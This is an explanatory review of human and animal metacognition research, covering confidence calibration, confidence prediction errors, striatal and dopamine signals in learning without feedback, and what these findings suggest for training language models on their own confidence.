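# What human metacognition research predicts about AI systems that learn from their own confidence

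## What does it mean to learn from one's own confidence?

Learning from one's own confidence means treating the sense of having been right as if it were external feedback. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied this in people and animals, mostly in tasks where nobody tells the learner the correct answer. Since 2025, AI researchers have trained language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in a similar way, using the model's certainty or the agreement among its answers as the reward.

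A radiologist who reads mammograms could use such a method. Many times a day she decides whether a shadow is a tumour, but only surgery can settle a case, and most of her patients never have surgery. So she gets very little external feedback, which is information from outside the learner about whether an answer was right. Her position is common. *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence* (Rouault, Dayan and Fleming, 2019) points out that the outcome of a real decision can be ambiguous or late, and sometimes never arrives.

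Suppose some of the radiologist's patients have worked with a chemical that causes cancer, but she does not yet know that it does. In *Metacognitive ability predicts learning cue-stimulus associations in the absence of external feedback*, Hainguerlot, Vergnaud and de Gardelle (2018) ask whether she could find out from her own readings. Her diagnoses alone would help a little, because if they are better than chance, she will report more tumours among the exposed patients. Her confidence might help much more. If she felt sure whenever she was right and unsure whenever she was wrong, she could work out the correct diagnosis for every patient and compare tumour rates in the exposed and unexposed groups. If her confidence were unrelated to her accuracy, she could learn no more than she could from the diagnoses alone. The researchers tested this idea with 65 people on a dot-counting task, and participants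 whose confidence was more informative were more likely to spot the useful cues.

### How good is a feeling of certainty?

Confidence here means a learner's estimate of the chance that its own answer is correct. People can report it as a percentage. Researchers can also infer it from behaviour. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) notes, for example, that a rat waits longer for its food when it is surer of its decision. For a language model, researchers can read confidence from the model's probabilities.

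Confidence can be good or bad in two separate ways, and the difference matters for everything that follows. One is calibration, the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give the example of a weather forecaster: if she puts the chance of rain at 60% and it rains on 60% of those days, she is well calibrated. The other is metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates a learner's correct answers from its errors. (Metacognition is the general word for monitoring one's own thinking.)

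An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Two radiologists read the same five scans and make the same two mistakes.

| Scan | Diagnosis | Reader A's confidence | Reader B's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 60% | 90% |
| 2 | wrong | 60% | 80% |
| 3 | right | 60% | 90% |
| 4 | right | 60% | 90% |
| 5 | wrong | 60% | 80% |
| All five | 60% right | 60% on average | 86% on average |

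Reader A is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence is useless for finding her mistakes. Reader B, whose ratings follow an example in Fleming and Lau, overrates herself by 26 points, yet anyone who knew her rating habits could identify both of her errors. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes a more extreme case, in which someone gives 100% to every correct answer and 99% to every wrong one. That person has perfect sensitivity but is extremely overconfident.

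A common measure of sensitivity is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Reader A scores 0.5, which is chance level, and Reader B scores 1.

Metacognitive sensitivity scores are flawed because they rise when the task gets easier. Someone who guesses on every scan will be right about half the time, but only by luck, so their confidence can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Low sensitivity on a hard task may therefore reflect only the difficulty of the task. Psychologists correct for this with metacognitive efficiency, which is metacognitive sensitivity relative to task performance. The usual measure starts from d′ ("d-prime"), which expresses how well a person tells two kinds of stimulus apart, in standard deviations. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the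 person's confidence ratings. Efficiency is the ratio meta-d′/d′. If a reader's d′ is 2.0 and her meta-d′ is 1.4, the ratio is 0.7, which means that her confidence failed to reflect 30% of the evidence behind her decisions.

The ratio has limits. It suits tasks with two possible answers, becomes unstable when d′ is close to zero, and can exceed 1 when a person keeps gathering evidence between the answer and the rating. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures by lowering the confidence on a few correct trials in real data and raising it on a few wrong ones. A valid measure should drop after this change, and all 17 did. In one dataset, altering only 2% of trials cut the average meta-d′ from 1.14 to 0.98. But most of the measures had poor test-retest reliability, so a person's score on one day is a weak guide to their score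 on another. This calls for some caution about any study, including the radiologist's, that sorts individuals by how good their confidence is.

Servajean and Servajean computed the same ratio for GPT-5 and two other language models on three text-judging tasks, and every value fell between 0.5 and 1.

Going without feedback can also distort the self-assessment that the radiologist would have to use in its place. Rouault and colleagues had 29 people judge which of two boxes held more dots, in easy and difficult versions, with and without feedback. Accuracy was about 85% on the easy version and 67% on the difficult one, whether or not people got feedback. But they rated themselves lower when they got none. When asked which task should decide their bonus, they picked a difficult task with feedback more often than an easy one without it, even though they had done clearly better on the easy one.

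### Learning from a prediction error

To see how confidence could teach anything, it helps to start with how rewards do. A standard account is the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which came out of research on conditioning. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, explain it with slot machines. The player keeps a running estimate of what each machine is worth and corrects it after every play:

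new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what the player got and what she expected. The learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that gap she closes after each play. Suppose she values a machine at 0.50, her learning rate is 0.1, and the machine pays out 1. The new value is 0.50 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.55. Had it paid nothing, the value would have fallen to 0.45. If the machine pays out on 80% of plays, her estimate climbs to around 0.80 and the payouts keep it near there, because four small upward corrections then cancel one large downward one.

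Now take the payout away. Guggenmos, Wilbertz and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic confidence signals guide perceptual learning in the absence of external feedback*, proposed that people then use a confidence prediction error: present confidence minus the confidence the learner expected from past trials. Ptasczynski, Steinecker and colleagues (2022), in *The value of confidence*, wrote the idea out for choices between options of different value. In their model the learner keeps a running average of past confidence, and without feedback the value of the chosen option changes like this:

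new value = old value + transfer rate × (present confidence − expected confidence)

Suppose the player's usual confidence is 0.60, her confidence in this choice is 0.90, and the transfer rate is 0.1. The value rises from 0.50 to 0.53. Her expected confidence also rises slightly, so a confidence of 0.90 will increase the value slightly less next time.

Subtracting average confidence cancels out a constant excess of confidence and leaves sensitivity, at least in the simple arithmetic of the two radiologists. Reader A's confidence is always 60%, so every prediction error is zero and she learns nothing, however well calibrated she is. Reader B's confidence averages 86%. Her prediction errors are +4 points for correct diagnoses and −6 for wrong ones, so she strengthens the right readings and weakens the wrong ones despite her overconfidence.

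A learner that relies on its own confidence loses outside correction. If the player is 0.90 sure of a machine that would have paid nothing, the reward rule lowers the machine's value to 0.45, while the confidence rule raises it to 0.53. The higher value makes the machine easier to choose with confidence, and the extra confidence raises its value again. Strengthening one's own predictions by learning from them as if they were correct is called self-reinforcement. Ptasczynski and colleagues expected it to strengthen people's existing preferences, but took no position on whether that is good or bad for the learner. It could protect a preference against forgetting and random slips, whether or not the preference is sound.

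*Distinct basal ganglia contributions to learning from implicit and explicit value signals* (Balsdon, Pisauro and Philiastides, 2024) gives reasons for and against learning from confidence. Confidence is imprecise and open to bias, so a learner might do better to wait for real feedback, even if feedback is rare. But confidence comes in degrees, so it can be higher for a clear perception than for a lucky guess, whereas a verdict of "correct" is the same for both. In the paper's experiment, participants got feedback on half of the trials, and the learning model that best fitted their behaviour used confidence on every trial.

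### What a language model does

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, that might come next. The software randomly draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because the draws are random, the same question can produce different answers on different tries.

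Steyvers and Peters describe two ways to measure a model's confidence without asking the model to report it. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can use the probability the model assigns to each of A, B, C and D. They can also ask the same question many times and count how often each answer comes up. If 14 of 20 tries give the same number, confidence in that number is 0.7. The second method resembles the psychologist Asher Koriat's theory that people's feeling of certainty depends on how consistently the answers that come to mind agree. Both methods measure how strongly the model favors an answer, whether or not the answer is correct.

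The model first learns these probabilities from huge amounts of text. Developers can then change them through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, receives rewards for some of them, and becomes more likely to produce answers like the rewarded ones. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a Chinese reasoning model, describes an evaluation that extracts the final answer from the model's text and uses fixed rules to compare it with the correct one. The same kind of check can supply a reward.

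*Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a widely used method uses such marks to train a model. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and each answer scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so the right answers are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The algorithm divides these differences by the spread of scores in the group, then makes the above-average answers more probable and the below-average ones less probable. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Training on checked answers can have large effects. In figures collected in the paper, DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 71.0% on a 2024 American mathematics competition, against 39.2% for DeepSeek-V3, its listed baseline.

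The group average has the same function as expected confidence in the human model, since only a departure from the usual level leads to any change. This likeness is inferred from the two formulas, and neither research group reported it. It shows how small a change turns one kind of training into the other. A developer can replace the checker with the model's certainty, or with the majority among its answers, and leave the rest of the procedure as it was. Both versions are called self-confidence training. A wrong answer that the model is certain about then earns the same reward as a correct one would have.

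### From people to models

The question is therefore when learning from confidence raises accuracy, and whether language models meet those conditions. Human and animal experiments are a good place to look for the conditions because they include both successes and failures. Steyvers and Peters already suggest that confidence prediction errors could help artificial agents learn.

Findings about people may only partly carry over to language models. Steyvers and Peters reviewed the evidence and found that people and models tend to be overconfident on the same tasks and can reach a similar degree of sensitivity. But they also think that human confidence usually rests on a second look at the evidence behind a decision, and that a model may not take this second look unless a prompt calls for it. In the experiment by Ptasczynski and colleagues, each stretch without feedback lasted between 5 and 15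 trials, and learning changed the values of a few symbols in their model of the participants' learning. Reinforcement learning on a language model can run through many thousands of answers, so a drift too slow to show up in 15 trials could dominate a training run. It also changes the same network that the model uses for everything else.

For these reasons, a finding about people can suggest a hypothesis about models but can't prove it. The radiologist's case, for example, suggests that self-confidence training should help most where a model's confidence best separates its correct answers from its errors. Only experiments on models can confirm this, and if they contradicted it, the finding about people would still stand. The experiments also have to test each task separately. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent textbook-style account, reports that both calibration and sensitivity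 vary with the task, the subject area and the model, so a model whose confidence is a good guide to its accuracy in algebra may have no such guide to learn from in medicine.

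## How can confidence replace feedback when people practise?

People get better at difficult visual judgements by practising them, even when nobody tells them which answers were right. Psychologists have reported this since the 1950s. Guggenmos and colleagues tested whether confidence prediction errors could explain this improvement by training people in a brain scanner without feedback.

### Learning to see a faint pattern

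Participants judged whether a blurred patch of stripes was tilted 20 degrees clockwise or counterclockwise from a reference axis. The patch appeared in a field of visual noise in the upper right of the screen for a tenth of a second. Participants rated their confidence on a slider before pressing a button to report the direction. Most experiments ask for the answer first, but Guggenmos and colleagues told the study's reviewers at *eLife* that they had avoided this because choosing an answer can inflate people's confidence in it.

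The researchers recruited 30 young women, choosing one sex to limit differences in brain size, and excluded one who did not keep her eyes on the centre of the screen. They measured skill by the contrast threshold, the contrast at which a person gets about 80% of answers right. During training, a computer made the patch fainter when a participant did well and clearer when she made mistakes, so improvement appeared as a lower threshold rather than more correct answers. Participants could in principle have used these adjustments to judge how well they were doing, but when asked afterwards, they said they had not noticed them. Training consisted of nine runs of 48 trials, half of them at a fixed contrast, and used only one reference axis, either horizontal or vertical. The researchers tested participants on both axes a week before training, a day after it and about ten weeks after it.

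The average threshold fell from 8.64% contrast in the first training run to 7.68% in the last, a drop of about a ninth. In a test the next day, participants had improved on the trained axis but not on the other. Some of the advantage remained after ten weeks, though by then the statistical evidence was weak (p = 0.047).

Answers with the lowest confidence ratings were right about as often as guesses, and accuracy rose steadily with confidence. A participant's average confidence had almost no relation to how much she learned (r = 0.07). This fits the example of the two radiologists, in which subtracting expected confidence cancelled out a constant excess of confidence.

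### A network that learns from its own certainty

To explain the improvement, Guggenmos and colleagues built a model with two detectors and two decision units. The detectors measure how much clockwise and counterclockwise tilt an image contains, which the researchers call orientation energy. Each decision unit stands for one answer, and each detector connects to both units. The connection to the matching unit has a signal weight, and the connection to the opposite unit has a noise weight:

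activity of a unit = signal weight × matching energy + noise weight × opposite energy

decision value = clockwise activity − counterclockwise activity

A positive decision value makes a clockwise answer more likely, and a negative one makes a counterclockwise answer more likely. The model's confidence is the absolute decision value multiplied by a scaling factor.

In an invented trial with a clockwise patch, the energies are 0.8 clockwise and 0.4 counterclockwise, both signal weights are 1.0 and both noise weights are 0.5. The clockwise unit's activity is 1.0 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.00, and the counterclockwise unit's is 1.0 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.80. The decision value is the difference, 0.20. If the answer is "clockwise" and the scaling factor is 4, confidence is 4 × 0.20 = 0.80. If expected confidence was 0.60, the confidence prediction error is 0.80 − 0.60 = +0.20.

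Only the connections into the chosen unit now change:

weight change = learning rate × confidence prediction error × detector energy × activity of the chosen unit

With a learning rate of 0.1, the signal weight rises by 0.1 × 0.20 × 0.8 × 1.00 = 0.016, and the noise weight by 0.1 × 0.20 × 0.4 × 1.00 = 0.008. Expected confidence also moves towards the latest value, at its own learning rate. The median rate among the participants was 0.53, which would raise expected confidence from 0.60 to about 0.71. At that rate, the three latest trials carry about 90% of the weight in a person's expected confidence.

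The last two factors in the rule, called Hebbian after the psychologist Donald Hebb, make a connection change most when the units at both ends are active. Comparing the clear trial with an unclear one that starts from the same weights and expectation shows why the rule has to include these two factors.

| Step | Clear trial | Unclear trial |
|---|---|---|
| Clockwise energy | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Counterclockwise energy | 0.4 | 0.5 |
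| Decision value | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Confidence | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Confidence prediction error | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| Change in signal weight | +0.0160 | −0.0133 |
| Change in noise weight | +0.0080 | −0.0095 |

Together the two trials raise the signal weight by 0.0027 and lower the noise weight by 0.0015. On the clear trial one detector was much more active than the other, so the signal weight gained twice as much as the noise weight. On the unclear trial the detectors were closer in activity, so the amounts the two weights lost were also closer.

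Without the Hebbian factors, both weights would gain 0.02 on the clear trial and lose 0.02 on the unclear one, and the model would learn nothing. The prediction error is a single number for the whole trial, so it contains no information about which connection is more useful. Raising both weights into the clockwise unit equally would only make the model answer "clockwise" more often, whatever the patch looked like.

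Earlier models of perceptual learning used a single weight for how strongly the visual evidence counted, so a disappointing trial reduced that weight and made the next judgement worse. In this model, disappointing trials are useful because they weaken the noise connections.

The researchers fitted the model to each participant's answers and calculated the prediction errors from that participant's actual confidence ratings. Over the training runs, signal weights rose and noise weights fell, and both changes were larger in people whose thresholds improved more (correlations of about 0.45). The model's predictions correlated more strongly with people's choices (r = 0.64) than with their confidence (r = 0.32).

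The learning rule does not depend on whether the answer was right. Suppose the starting weights were reversed, with 0.5 for the signal connections and 1.0 for the noise connections. The same clear clockwise patch would then produce the answer "counterclockwise" with a confidence of 0.80, and the wrong connection would gain 0.016. The model improves only if its weights already favour the correct answers. The participants had help with this because they practised on full-contrast patches before the first test. In their reply to the reviewers, Guggenmos and colleagues suggested that people can generate their own feedback because they know what a clear patch looks like.

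### Would exposure alone have been enough?

People who practise without feedback might instead improve simply by seeing the same kind of image many times. Balsdon and colleagues raise this possibility, which they call mere exposure, though their own experiment supports learning from confidence.

The comparison with the untrained axis rules out general effects of practice, such as getting used to the task, because these should have helped on both axes. But participants also saw far more patches on the trained axis, so exposure alone could explain the result.

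The model also cannot settle whether people learn from confidence or from exposure alone. If a constant 0.2 replaces the confidence prediction error, every trial strengthens the connections, however confident the person felt. The two trials in the table then raise the signal weight by 0.029 and the noise weight by 0.018, so the gap on which the decision value depends still widens. Unlike learning from confidence, exposure alone would raise the noise weights, and Guggenmos and colleagues found that these weights fell. But they estimated the weights with a model that assumed learning from confidence, and they reported no comparison with an exposure-only model.

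Guggenmos and colleagues conceded to the *eLife* reviewers that their model might fail when training mixes easy and difficult trials. After several easy trials, for example, expected confidence might be 0.80. If a faint patch that usually produces a confidence of 0.40 now produces 0.60, the learner has seen it unusually well and should strengthen the connections responsible. The model instead calculates a prediction error of −0.20 and weakens them.

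People seem to have the same difficulty. Guggenmos and colleagues pointed to a 2006 experiment in which Seitz and colleagues mixed easy and difficult trials without feedback, hoping the easy ones would help with the difficult ones. Participants did not improve at all. An unreliable expectation would explain this, whereas exposure alone gives no obvious reason for it. But mixing stimuli also impairs learning when participants do get feedback, so the result is better evidence that people learn from prediction errors than that those errors come from confidence.

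### Does the brain treat confidence as a reward?

The brain scans were a more direct test. The researchers used functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity by several seconds. They looked mainly at the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds when a reward is larger or smaller than expected.

Activity there rose at the start of a trial, and rose more when the model's expected confidence was higher. After the patch appeared, activity went up on high-confidence trials and down on low-confidence ones. Earlier studies had found a similar pattern when people won or lost money. Activity also followed the confidence prediction error in both the ventral striatum and the ventral tegmental area, a part of the midbrain with many dopamine neurons.

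The reviewers questioned the timing. In the standard account, dopamine neurons respond first to a cue that predicts a reward, and then to the reward itself if it differs from the prediction. In this experiment, the first response came before participants had any information about the coming trial. The second came when the patch appeared, which seems a more likely time for a prediction than for an outcome. The reviewers suggested that the brain may only have been reacting to a surprising image.

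Guggenmos and colleagues replied that the start of a trial works as a cue, because people have learned roughly how confident they usually feel, and that the confidence itself is the outcome. Studies with moving images had found that brain activity predicts confidence within 200 to 300 milliseconds of the image appearing. Participants received no feedback afterwards, so they had nothing later to anticipate.

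The researchers also checked whether the striatum was merely responding to unusually visible patches. Orientation energy explained only a small part of the striatum's activity and was related more to activity in other regions, including the right prefrontal cortex, where an earlier study had found responses to surprising images. This is good evidence against the suggestion that the striatum was responding to surprise. The timing is harder to judge because the patch and the feeling of confidence arrive almost together.

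The study's most important brain result is that participants whose left ventral striatum followed the confidence prediction error more closely improved more (r = 0.40). On the right side, the correlation was 0.27 and not statistically significant. With only 29 participants, the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.04 to 0.67 for the left-side correlation. There is probably some relationship, but the sample is too small to show whether it is weak or strong.

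### Practice with feedback half of the time

Balsdon and colleagues separated the decision from its outcome. Their participants watched a cloud of moving dots and judged whether it was drifting left or right. They could then bet on their answer, to gain or lose two points instead of one. A few seconds later, they saw the points they had won or lost on half of the trials, and on the rest they saw two question marks and had to estimate their points. The researchers analysed data from 23 of the 30 people they recruited, with 300 trials each.

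The share of dots moving in a common direction was about 10 percentage points lower in the last block than in the first. Participants' sensitivity (d′) did not clearly change, whereas simulated participants who never learned became much less sensitive. Participants had therefore improved, but external feedback on half of the trials could by itself explain the improvement.

To find out whether people also learned on the half of the trials without feedback, the researchers looked at what each participant did next. After one of these trials, she was more likely to give the same answer to the same direction of motion if she had bet. Positive feedback had a similar effect, so betting seemed to work like being told the answer was correct.

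Some of this difference would appear without any learning, because people bet more often when they are right. Suppose someone who never learns is right on 80% of the trials she bets on, 60% of the others, and 70% overall. When the same direction comes up again, she will repeat her previous answer 62% of the time after a bet and 54% of the time after no bet. Testing the difference against zero (p < 0.001) therefore overstates the evidence. A fairer comparison is with simulated participants who learned only from external feedback. They did not reproduce the difference found in real people, but this result was only just significant (p = 0.046).

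The comparison of three learning models gives firmer support. The model that used confidence on every trial fitted the data better than one that learned only from external feedback and one that used confidence only when feedback was missing. All three had the same number of adjustable parameters. On the Bayesian information criterion, a measure of fit on which lower is better, the best model scored 82 points lower than the feedback-only model and 32 points lower than the other. Balsdon and colleagues warn that even this model misses some features of the data, and that they did not set out to find the exact learning rule.

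The study combined functional MRI with electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp and tracks timing much more precisely. The researchers trained a classifier to tell from the EEG whether a participant was about to bet. Its output gave a graded estimate of confidence for every trial, whereas the bet was only a yes or a no. On trials without feedback, the pattern that marked confidence after the decision reappeared about 0.4 seconds after the start of the outcome stage. This is useful evidence on the reviewers' question about timing, because an outcome signal occurred well after the image had gone. But participants had been told to estimate their points at that moment, so the signal may not arise unprompted.

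External feedback was associated with activity in the lower, ventral part of the striatum, and confidence at the outcome stage with activity in the upper, dorsal part on the left. Guggenmos and colleagues had found their confidence signal in the ventral part. The results could differ because the two experiments measured confidence at different moments, or because only the later one also gave external feedback. The later result still makes it harder to argue that the brain simply processes confidence through its ordinary reward system.

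Both signals may come together in the external globus pallidus, a neighbouring structure that helps control action. Its activity was related to confidence after a decision and to external feedback later in the trial. When it was more closely coupled with the thalamus, the insula and part of the prefrontal cortex, feedback and bets had more influence on the next answer. Balsdon and colleagues thought of this explanation after seeing the data, and they describe part of the evidence as a small effect that needs further study.

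### Can confidence make a sound pleasant?

If confidence is a kind of reward, it should have other effects that rewards have. Ptasczynski and colleagues had studied whether confidence changes the value of options people choose between. Members of the same research group then tried Pavlovian conditioning, in which a neutral signal acquires value by coming before something good or bad. Participants heard a short melody before a dot-motion task that left them either confident or unsure.

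In *Is confidence a form of internal reward?*, Wolf, Nemecek and colleagues reported results from 52 people. Each of two sessions began with a block in which the melodies and the dots appeared separately, followed by three blocks that paired them and a final block that separated them again. Pleasantness ratings rose more for the melody that came before high confidence than for the other one (p = 0.001). The effect appeared in the first pairing block and shrank in the final block, as it does in ordinary conditioning when the reward stops (extinction). It was similar whether or not people had noticed the pairing.

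An abstract in the MindBrainBody Institute's *MBB Symposium 2026 Booklet* (2026) reports the experiment with 63 participants, and the ratings again showed conditioning and extinction.

The bodily measures are less convincing. In the earlier results, the skin's electrical response was slightly larger for the high-confidence melody, but it was small and did not have the usual shape. The 2026 poster by Prugger, Wolf and colleagues, *Confidence as Internally-generated Reward in Pavlovian Conditioning*, reports that heart-rate responses to the melodies grew after the pairing but did not differ between the two. Both responses could have grown because participants learned that any melody announces a task. *Confidence-based learning*, the German Research Foundation's summary of the project, describes both the behavioural and the physiological effects as similar to those of external reward, which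 is more than the poster's heart-rate results support.

Prugger and colleagues name two further limits. They had no neutral melody for comparison, so the difference in ratings might come partly from dislike of the melody that signalled a difficult task. People who felt more confident also performed better, so they may have liked a melody because it signalled an easy task or likely success, rather than because of the feeling of confidence itself.

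### Did confidence cause the learning?

The same problem affects the training experiments. Confidence, accuracy and stimulus visibility normally rise and fall together, so a brain signal that follows one will often follow the others. The *eLife* reviewers suggested changing confidence without changing accuracy, for example by altering the brightness of the stimulus. Guggenmos and colleagues agreed that this was an open question, as was whether the brain would produce the same signals if nobody asked for a confidence rating.

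In *Confidence Modulated Reinforcement Learning*, Desender (2023) manipulated people's confidence in a two-armed bandit, a task in which they repeatedly choose between two options and try to find the better one. This changed how people made their choices but not how they learned, which counts against the idea that confidence always drives learning. It is weaker evidence about practice without feedback, because people doing bandit tasks usually see what each choice earns and so have less need to use confidence in place of feedback.

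Guggenmos and colleagues accepted that functional MRI cannot show that confidence signals caused the improvement. They thought only more invasive methods might show this, such as optogenetics, which uses light to switch selected neurons on or off. Researchers use such methods mainly in animals.

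## Do animals learn from their own evaluation?

Animal experiments can test whether a brain signal causes learning. Because animals can't rate their confidence on a scale, researchers have to give them a reason to show how sure they are.

### Waiting for an uncertain reward

In *Neural correlates, computation and behavioural impact of decision confidence*, Kepecs, Uchida and colleagues (2008) trained rats to sort mixtures of two odours into two categories. Mixtures near the category boundary were hard to sort. When the reward was delayed, rats were more willing to wait for it on trials where a model of the decision predicted high confidence. The firing rates of many neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, also matched the model.

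A rat in that task could only stay or start a new trial, which gave a yes-or-no measure. Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, used a continuous measure, how long a rat would wait for its reward. Ten rats sniffed a mixture of two odours and went to a port on the left or right, depending on which odour was stronger. After a correct choice, a drop of water arrived within 0.5 to 8 seconds. After a wrong choice nothing happened, so the rat had to decide when to give up. The researchers also withheld the water on 10–15% of correct trials so that they could measure how long a rat would wait when it was right.

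A rat that wants as much water as possible should leave once its chance of getting water in the next moment falls below what it could earn by starting again. From this principle the researchers derived the best waiting time:

waiting time = τ × ln[ confidence / (1 − confidence) × (1 − κτ) / κτ ]

Here τ describes the typical delay before water arrives (1.5 seconds), and κ is the average number of rewards per second in the session. If κ is 0.2, a rat with a confidence of 0.6 should wait about 1.9 seconds, and a rat with a confidence of 0.9 about 4.6 seconds. The real rats behaved much like this, with accuracy rising from chance on the shortest waits to nearly perfect on the longest. *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence* reports that in another rat experiment, waiting time followed confidence much more closely than reaction time did.

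When the rats were right, they waited longer on easy mixtures than on hard ones, but when they were wrong, they gave up sooner on the easy ones. According to the model, this happens because a rat gets an easy mixture wrong only if its impression of the smell was unusually poor, and a poor impression gives little confidence. Researchers have used the same pattern to look for confidence in neural activity, though *Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons* cautions that the pattern does not hold in general.

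Lak and colleagues then used a drug to silence the orbitofrontal cortex in four rats. The rats sorted odours as accurately as before and waited as long on average, but their waiting times became a poorer guide to whether they were right. The drug had therefore reduced their metacognitive sensitivity alone, the kind of change the *eLife* reviewers had wanted to see tested. But these rats had already mastered the task, so the experiment can't show whether an animal with less reliable confidence also learns less.

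### Confidence as an expectation

Lak, Nomoto and colleagues (2017), in *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Signal Belief in Choice Accuracy during a Perceptual Decision*, recorded from dopamine neurons while monkeys made difficult perceptual choices. The neurons' activity depended on the average reward that a stimulus brought, but it also predicted, before the monkey began to choose, whether the choice would be correct.

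Lak, Okun and colleagues (2020), in *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value*, studied what such signals do in mice. A striped patch, sometimes clear and sometimes faint, appeared on the left or right, and the mouse turned a wheel to indicate the side. Correct choices earned water, and wrong ones triggered a burst of noise. Correct choices on one side earned twice as much water as on the other (2.4 microlitres against 1.2), and the better side changed without warning every 50 to 350 trials.

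The model that fitted the mice's choices is the Rescorla-Wagner rule with a different expectation:

predicted value = confidence × learned value of the chosen side

The prediction error is the reward minus this predicted value. Suppose a side has a learned value of 0.80, the water reward is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. A mouse that is 0.95 sure predicts 0.76, so the prediction error is 0.24 and the learned value rises to 0.824. A mouse that is 0.55 sure predicts 0.44, so the prediction error is 0.56 and the learned value rises to 0.856.

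The mice followed this pattern. After a correct choice on a faint patch, they were more likely to choose the same side on the next trial (p = 0.01), but not after a correct choice on a clear patch (p = 0.56). This habit reduced the water they earned, because the patches came in random order. *Reinforcement biases subsequent perceptual decisions when confidence is low* (Lak, Hueske and colleagues, 2020) found the same habit in six datasets from four laboratories, covering mice, rats and people, and again it did not improve accuracy. A slow drift in an animal's preference for one side could produce a similar pattern, so the researchers subtracted any bias already present on the trial before the reward. In rats, the effect remained (p = 0.003).

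In the human models of learning without feedback, high confidence strengthens a choice, but in the mouse model it reduces how much the mouse learns from a success. This is because the mouse model subtracts the expected reward from the actual reward, and high confidence raises the expected reward. The mice still received water or noise after every choice, so their confidence adjusted how much they learned from external feedback and did not replace it.

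The mouse experiments provide the causal evidence that brain scans of people could not. When the researchers used light to activate dopamine neurons as the water arrived, the mice became more likely to choose the same side again. Suppressing the neurons had the opposite effect. The researchers also suppressed the medial prefrontal cortex, where activity followed predicted value, for 450 milliseconds after the patch appeared. This did not change the current choice, but the mice learned more from the reward, as they should if they had expected less.

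Activating the dopamine neurons when the patch appeared changed neither the mice's choices nor their learning. This is some evidence against the idea, suggested by the striatal findings in people, that a dopamine response to a clear percept can produce learning by itself. It does not refute the idea, because a mouse that is about to receive water may not need to learn from anything else.

### A bird that hears itself sing wrongly

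Birdsong is the clearest case of learning without an outside reward. A young male zebra finch memorises the song of an adult tutor, often his father, and then spends a couple of months learning to copy it (*Dopamine for performance evaluation*). He makes tens or even hundreds of thousands of attempts with no coaching or reward, according to Duke University School of Medicine's *How songbirds learn to sing, one brain connection at a time*.

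In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds* (2016), Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues tested whether dopamine neurons respond to a bird's mistakes. They chose one syllable in the song of each of 26 zebra finches. About 44% of the time the bird sang that syllable, a computer played a 50-millisecond sound over it, at the normal loudness of song, so that the bird heard itself sing it wrong.

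Of 125 neurons in the ventral tegmental area, 17 responded to the distortion. Their firing fell by an average of 75% shortly after a distorted syllable. When the computer did not distort the syllable, their firing rose by 77% at the moment the distortion would have come. The researchers could trace 14 of the 125 neurons to Area X, a part of the basal ganglia that birds need for song learning, and 13 of those 14 responded in this way.

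The rise in firing after an undistorted syllable resembles the response to an unexpected reward, and its size depended on what the bird had come to expect. In ten birds, the computer distorted one syllable about half the time and another about a fifth of the time. An undistorted version raised firing by 67% for the first syllable and by only 22% for the second.

The neurons did not respond when the researchers played distorted song to a bird that was not singing, which suggests that they were not responding to a sound the birds disliked. In ten of the 26 birds, moreover, the sound was a piece of the bird's own song in the wrong place. *Shared mechanisms of auditory and non-auditory vocal learning in the songbird brain* still treats the question of whether birds dislike such sounds as difficult. Bursts of white noise, which other experiments use, can startle a bird into breaking off its song,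 yet birds can also come to prefer a perch where they hear such noise.

### Dopamine in young birds

The birds in that experiment already knew their songs, and a computer generated the errors. Gadagkar's group later studied ordinary learning in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement* (Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues, 2025). They measured dopamine in Area X of six young males from day 61 of life to day 100. Zebra finches have usually memorised the tutor's song by day 35, and the researchers had separated these birds from their families at about day 47. The birds therefore practised from memory alone.

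For each of 25 syllables, the researchers measured how far each attempt was from the version the bird sang as an adult, and compared this distance with the average for the previous 11 attempts. Dopamine rose after the best tenth of attempts for 24 of the 25 syllables, and fell after the worst tenth for all 25. Over the next 600 attempts on the same day, the song tended to move towards the versions that had come with more dopamine.

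The researchers scored quality against the bird's own adult song, which weakens this result. A bird that repeated whatever happened to raise its dopamine would also end up with an adult song close to its high-dopamine attempts, even if it was not copying a tutor. Another analysis makes that explanation less likely. When a young bird was learning a sound from the tutor's version of a syllable, attempts that contained the sound came with more dopamine than attempts that did not.

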